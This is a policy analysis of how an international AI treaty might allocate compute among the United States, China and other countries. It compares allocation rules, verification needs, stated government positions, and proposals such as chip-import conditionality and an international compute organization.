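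Military competition moved to whatever the weapons treaties left out. Navies built cruisers after 1922, and the superpowers added warheads after 1972. A limit on H100-equivalents would leave out memory bandwidth and software, so countries would have good reason to improve both.

All four treaties set dates for reconsidering their terms. The naval treaty required a conference after about eight years to consider new technology, SALT I expired after five, the nuclear treaty has reviews every five years, and the Montreal Protocol requires a new assessment at least every four. Those intervals would be long for chips. If a quarter of the working chips wore out each year, fewer than a quarter of those counted at signing would still work after five years.

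## Which rules could let shares change, and who would accept them?

An agreement can let shares change even if every chip stays in the custody of its host state. Whether they change depends on the allocation rule, which sets who may add chips, who must give some up, and who may use them. The rules that would change shares fastest either take chips away from the United States or require a large supply of new chips, which would also make a breakout quicker.

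Governments have said little directly about such rules, so any guess about their reactions has to rest on their statements about exports, inspection and access.

### Six rules, one starting point

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States, 10 in China and 18 in all other countries. At the end of 2025, one unit was about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many units each would hold under six rules, with shares in brackets where the total changes.

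| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings frozen | 72 | 10 | 18 | No net additions |
| Everyone cuts by half | 36 (72%) | 5 (10%) | 9 (18%) | The baseline count, and the destruction of chips |
| Ceiling of 41 for each of the two powers, at first | 41 (59%) | 10 (14%) | 18 (26%) | Holdings, including American chips abroad |
| The same, if China fills its ceiling | 41 | 41 | 18 | The same |
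| New chips split in thirds, replacement production, after four years | 46 | 26 | 28 | Factory output, deliveries and worn-out chips |
| New chips split in thirds, stock growing 2.5-fold, after one year | 122 (49%) | 60 (24%) | 68 (27%) | Factory output and deliveries |
| At most 10 units per country for AI research | 72, of which 10 for research | 10, all for research if it likes | 18, all for research if they like | What each chip is doing |
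| Large hosts reserve a tenth of their capacity for states with few chips | 72, of which it uses 65 | 10, of which it uses 9 | 18, but they use 26 | That the reserved capacity is really available |

Going by the forecasts, a freeze would probably help China for a few years and hurt countries that have few chips but big plans. It is also the easiest rule to verify, because any new chip that doesn't replace an old one is a violation.

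Equal percentage cuts leave shares unchanged, although they sound fairer. If every country destroys half of its chips, the United States gives up 36 units and China gives up 5. The gap between them falls from 62 units to 31, and a breakout takes either of them twice as long. Small holders would probably ask for an exemption, since a country with only one useful data center could lose half of it.

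Cuts also make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose China has 10 units, declares 8 and hides 2. If it destroys 4 of the declared units, it has 6 left, and the hidden share rises from a fifth to a third.

Equal ceilings would favor China most clearly, at least on paper. At a ceiling of 41, the United States would have to remove 31 units and China could add 31. But Chinese companies will make only about 5 units' worth of chips in 2026. If a quarter of China's stock wore out every year, that production could sustain at most 20 units. China would need imports or many more factories to reach its ceiling. Negotiators could spare the United States any cuts by setting the ceiling at 72, but that would let China multiply its compute sevenfold under a treaty meant to slow dangerous AI.

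A ceiling on only two countries could also be evaded. American companies could ship their 31 surplus units to Canada or Malaysia, which have no ceiling, and go on using them. All other countries together would then host 49 units, more than either power. The hosts would gain custody, but the United States would lose much less than the table suggests. To prevent this, inspectors would have to trace who owns and uses the chips, as well as where they are housed.

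Dividing new chips by a formula changes shares without taking a working chip from anyone. If the United States, China and everyone else each get a third of new chips, the gap in share between the two powers shrinks each year by the fraction of the stock that is new. If production only replaces the quarter of chips that wear out each year, the gap falls from 62 percentage points to about 20 in four years. If the stock instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap falls to 25 points in one year and 10 in two. The United States would have 122 units after that first year, up from 72, so the formula would be much easier for Washington to accept in a growing market. But China would have six times as many chips as before, which seems at odds with an agreement about restraint.

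The formula also matters a great deal. Allocating new chips by population would give the United States about 4%, China 17% and everyone else 79%. China would get much less than under a split into thirds. Supporters of a population formula could point out that the United States now has about 30 times as much AI compute per person as China. But a right to buy chips is worth little to a country that lacks the money to buy them or the electricity to run them, unless it can sell that right.

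A rule could limit how countries use their chips without changing how many they hold. For example, each country might be allowed to use up to 10 units for AI research and training, and have to keep the rest running approved models. China could then do as much lawful research as the United States, while American companies kept earning money from the other 62 units. Like the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, such a rule wouldn't shrink the American advantage in a breakout, and inspectors would have to tell research apart from other work.

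Guaranteed remote access would change who uses the chips but not who holds them. If the United States and China each reserved a tenth of their capacity, other countries would gain the use of about 8 units. At the price OpenAI paid for cloud computing in 2025, that much compute would rent for $29 billion a year, so the agreement would have to settle who pays. It would also have to define which states count as having few chips. China would lose the use of a unit if it counted as a large host, though its companies also rent compute abroad and would like guaranteed access too.

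The weakness of guaranteed access is that the host can still end it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that countries can't stockpile AI capabilities. A government that relies on foreign compute could lose it in a crisis, when its armed forces need it most.

### What has Washington said?

American officials have wanted to protect or widen the country's lead for years. In September 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like semiconductors, according to The Wire China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the United States had a comfortable lead in 2020 but that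 it had begun to shrink significantly by 2024.

These statements are hard to reconcile with equal ceilings or with a formula that gives China a third of new chips, but they leave more room for other countries' shares to grow. Kratsios wanted to defend the lead by exporting packages of American chips, algorithms and applications. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department asked groups of companies in March 2026 to propose such packages. If the program succeeds, the share of chips located in the United States could fall while American companies sell more chips and perhaps own more of them. Washington may therefore care less about keeping its 72% share than about whether the other 28% runs on American technology.

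Policy toward China is also less fixed than the speeches suggest. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the January 2026 rule on H200 sales essentially put into law what President Trump had already told Xi Jinping on social media. In November the administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A president who treats chip sales as part of a wider relationship might allow some in exchange for something else. Senators have proposed giving Congress a say over licenses to sell advanced chips to China, which would make such a deal harder.

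The two governments have made some progress on AI risks, but not on chips. In November, two months after agreeing to open their dialogue, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the November meeting. A consultant in Shenzhen told Ng that farm trade was a much easier subject.

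Analysts who favor an American lead give reasons that officials mostly leave out. McGuire argues that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States is clearly ahead, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If so, equal ceilings on chips would remove the one clear American advantage and leave China's in place. Washington could ask for something in return, but inspectors can't count talent or good ideas, and China can't easily hand them over.

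Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies as a group to stay ahead. They fear that authoritarian governments would use AI for repression. They also think such governments are more likely to cause a catastrophe, because their officials hide bad news, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl. A clear lead, they argue, would also reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. This last argument is much weaker if an agreement has already slowed the race and inspectors can enforce it, but the worries about repression and secrecy remain.

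But their case doesn't require the United States to keep its 72% share. They say democracies don't need a monopoly, and by their reasoning a data center in Finland or Canada is nearly as good as one in Texas. They could accept a formula that moved chips from the United States to its democratic partners, but probably not one that moved them to China.

### What has Beijing said?

Chinese officials talk mainly about access and cooperation. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for building more computing infrastructure and helping developing countries use AI. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Xi asked Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy. None of this commits China to a particular division of chips or shows whether it would accept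 a smaller share than the United States.

Two scholars at Fudan University, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, are much more specific about what they dislike. They examined a draft rule, withdrawn by the Commerce Department in March 2026, that would have sorted foreign buyers by order size. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed only light review. A buyer of more than 200,000 would have had to obtain security assurances from its government and invest in American AI. Yao and Li complain that such a system makes Washington the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure and lets it collect rents from everyone else. A White House official said at the time that the draft didn't reflect the president's views.

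Yao and Li also object that American officials could have claimed a right to enter foreign data centers and read their logs. They see this as a challenge to the host country's courts and data security, and describe the result as an American "enclave" on foreign soil.

National custody would answer part of this complaint. The host would keep legal control, and disclosure would go both ways, with Chinese inspectors visiting Memphis and American inspectors visiting Inner Mongolia. But foreigners would still enter the buildings and look at what the chips were doing. Yao and Li write as scholars, though, and the Chinese government could accept inspection by an equal that it would refuse from a supplier.

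They also think Washington may sell China a limited number of less capable chips because a complete ban would push Chinese companies to replace them, while rationing could keep China behind for a long time at lower cost. A Chinese official who shared this view would probably see any freeze, such as a permanent 10% share, as another way to keep China behind.

For most of 2026 China turned away H200s that American companies were allowed to sell it, which suggests that it doesn't simply want as many chips as possible. A formula that entitled China to a third of the world's new chips would mostly entitle it to more foreign ones. Beijing might prefer a smaller allowance that it could fill from its own factories, together with the right to import chipmaking machines.

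### What do other countries want?

Governments with few chips have asked for help more often than for quotas. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. It contains no formula for sharing compute.

Governments' actions are more informative. The European Commission's program to support very large AI data centers received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun almost a year later. The United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised about $1.4 trillion of investment in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, around half a percent of the world's compute. The Emirati promise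 covered much more than chips, but it suggests that at least one rich country would pay a lot to have chips on its own soil.

Governments have good reasons to want chips on their own soil. A host can tax a data center, insist on local partners and require that some data stay in the country. It can also bargain more easily with a company that has already spent money on a building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that even a country with a single-digit share of world compute could do real harm by threatening to switch that compute off. Guaranteed remote access would give a government none of these advantages, so many would see it as second best.

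Analysts disagree about the remedy. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle-sized powers develop advanced AI together. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary, these countries could build competitive models if they pooled their compute, talent and data. Such a pool could draw on the 18 units outside the United States and China, but American companies own about half of them. Without those chips, the pool would have about 9 units, slightly fewer than China.

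Panelists in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* put more weight on people and local companies than on hardware, and wanted local institutions to have a say in how compute is shared. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) argues that the important inequality is now in who can produce AI rather than who can use it. By that standard, remote access would help only if it let users train models.

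The table below compares the six rules with these positions. The entries are inferences because none of the governments has stated a view on these exact rules.

| Rule | United States | China | Countries with few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Possible, because it keeps the lead | Possible while China is losing ground, unlikely later | Mostly against |
| Equal percentage cuts | Unlikely, given the cost | Possible, but shares stay unequal | Against, unless small holders are exempt |
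| Equal ceilings | Very unlikely | Attractive, especially with chipmaking machines | Useful if American chips move to them |
| New chips by formula | Unlikely if China gets a large part | Attractive if it can make the chips itself | In favor |
| Limits on use | Possible, because it keeps its chips | Possible if inspection is mutual | Possible, but they gain little |
| Guaranteed access | Possible for partners, unlikely for China | Possible, and close to its official language | Welcome, but not enough |

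All three seem most likely to accept guaranteed access and limits on use, neither of which changes the distribution of chips. A rule that changes it would have to take something from the United States, or at least give China more than Washington now allows. The most promising exception is a formula that favors countries other than the two powers. It would fit American export policy and Chinese statements about developing countries, although both governments would want to know whose chips those countries would buy.

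### Chips in return for restraint

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would base chip imports on compliance with agreed safety rules, with no quotas. A country could import large numbers of advanced chips if it followed the rules, and very few if it didn't. An International AI Agency would help write the rules and check compliance. A country that failed could try again later.

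The threat works because a stockpile of chips would soon be outdated, so suppliers would keep their leverage as long as they kept making better ones. Only a few suppliers would have to join, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield would build up the system in four phases:

- Suppliers give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
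- Each seller in the chain becomes responsible for the chips it passes on, and auditors make random visits.
- Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One would send a chip a coded question and time the reply, since a chip in the wrong country takes slightly longer to answer. Another would slow the chip down or stop it unless it kept receiving permission to run.
- Suppliers refuse large orders from countries outside the agency's safeguards.

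Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows from 100 units to 250 in a year. Outside the agreement, China would get little beyond the 3% of new chips its own companies make, or 4.5 units. If it joined and bought 10% of new chips, it would get 15 units. The difference of 10.5 units is more than the 10 units China has now. China's share would stay at 10% if it joined and fall to about 6% if it didn't. The agreement wouldn't prevent China from buying more and overtaking the United States.

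This is the design closest to present American policy, and Belfield builds it on the existing export controls. He argues that it would be an improvement for China, because the controls now bar China from the best chips altogether, while the agreement would give it a way to regain access. But he expects that the agency would more likely begin as a club of American allies without China. Yao and Li's complaint about a gatekeeper would then fully apply, since China's rivals would decide whether it had behaved well enough to buy chips.

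Belfield admits that countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the rules. He also says the idea would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training across scattered sites, let countries build dangerous AI with fewer chips in one place. The suppliers' leverage over China is strong today, so the offer is worth most to Beijing now, when Washington has the least need to make it. That leverage could weaken in the 2030s if China learns to make competitive chips.

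### Compute under an international organization

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would put most advanced compute under a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources rather than in national custody. The organization would gather this compute into one or a few secure sites and develop advanced AI there. The plan is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries, recently at war with one another, under a common authority in the early 1950s.

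At first the organization could use its most advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safe and building defenses against its misuse. As the danger eased, states would regain control of some compute and run the organization's models on it for approved work. Quotas would change over time to reflect population and need, so that today's leader wouldn't keep its advantage.

The proposal is mainly concerned with competition between states. A country that lets AI run its economy and armed forces with little human control might outgrow a more careful one. An agreement giving every country equally good AI wouldn't remove this pressure, since governments could still race to automate. If one organization controlled most of the compute and shared the results, a country would lose less by being cautious.

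Several safeguards would limit the organization's power. A large enough minority of members could vote for a pause even if the organization objected. A share of members, perhaps 30%, could also switch off its chips remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States and China can each block enforcement against themselves.

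The United States has little obvious reason to join, since it would place far more compute under the organization than anyone else and expect a much smaller quota in return. MSADS argues that a race would be even worse for the United States, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack first. Under its proposal, France, Britain and other European countries would add to the pressure by strengthening their nuclear forces and warning that they might act against dangerous AI projects. MSADS leaves open whether this approach would do more good than harm. Such warnings could easily make American voters less willing to cooperate.

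The coal and steel precedent is also weaker than it looks. No member of that community held almost three quarters of the world's supply, and all six were growing closer politically. Their treaty took 11 months to negotiate, and the United States and China would start with much less trust.

MSADS holds that only an institution of this kind could run changing quotas, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that a formula for new chips can bring shares together while every chip stays in national custody. The real disagreement is over enforcement, since a country with custody can refuse to honor its neighbors' quotas, and an international organization might be able to overrule it. But MSADS would start from existing large training sites, most of which are in the United States. If the US government changed its mind, the organization would need more than legal title to keep control of those sites.

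### Custody and permission to use

Whoever has custody of a chip can switch it off, but permission to run work on it may come from a contract, a quota or an export license. A change of custody leaves these in place unless the agreement also changes them.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and every country hands 80% of its share to an international organization. Who can use those 80 units then depends entirely on what the organization does with them.

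| What happens to the 80 pooled units | United States can use | China can use | Everyone else can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries get back the use of what they handed over | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| The organization divides their use by population | 17.6 | 15.6 | 66.8 |
| The organization keeps them for its own work | 14.4 | 2 | 3.6 |

In the first row, the American lead in use is unchanged, even though the United States loses custody of most of its chips. China does best in the second row, but most of the gain there goes to other countries. In the third row, everyone has less, and the United States still has seven times as much as China.

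Use can also change while custody stays the same. ABC News reports that since November 2026, foreign data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries have had to identify who is using their American chips. Malaysia can keep the chips in its own buildings, under its own law, and still need an American license to rent large numbers of them to ByteDance. If the same license conditions still applied after the chips moved to an international organization, the organization would have custody, but the United States would still have a say over who used them.
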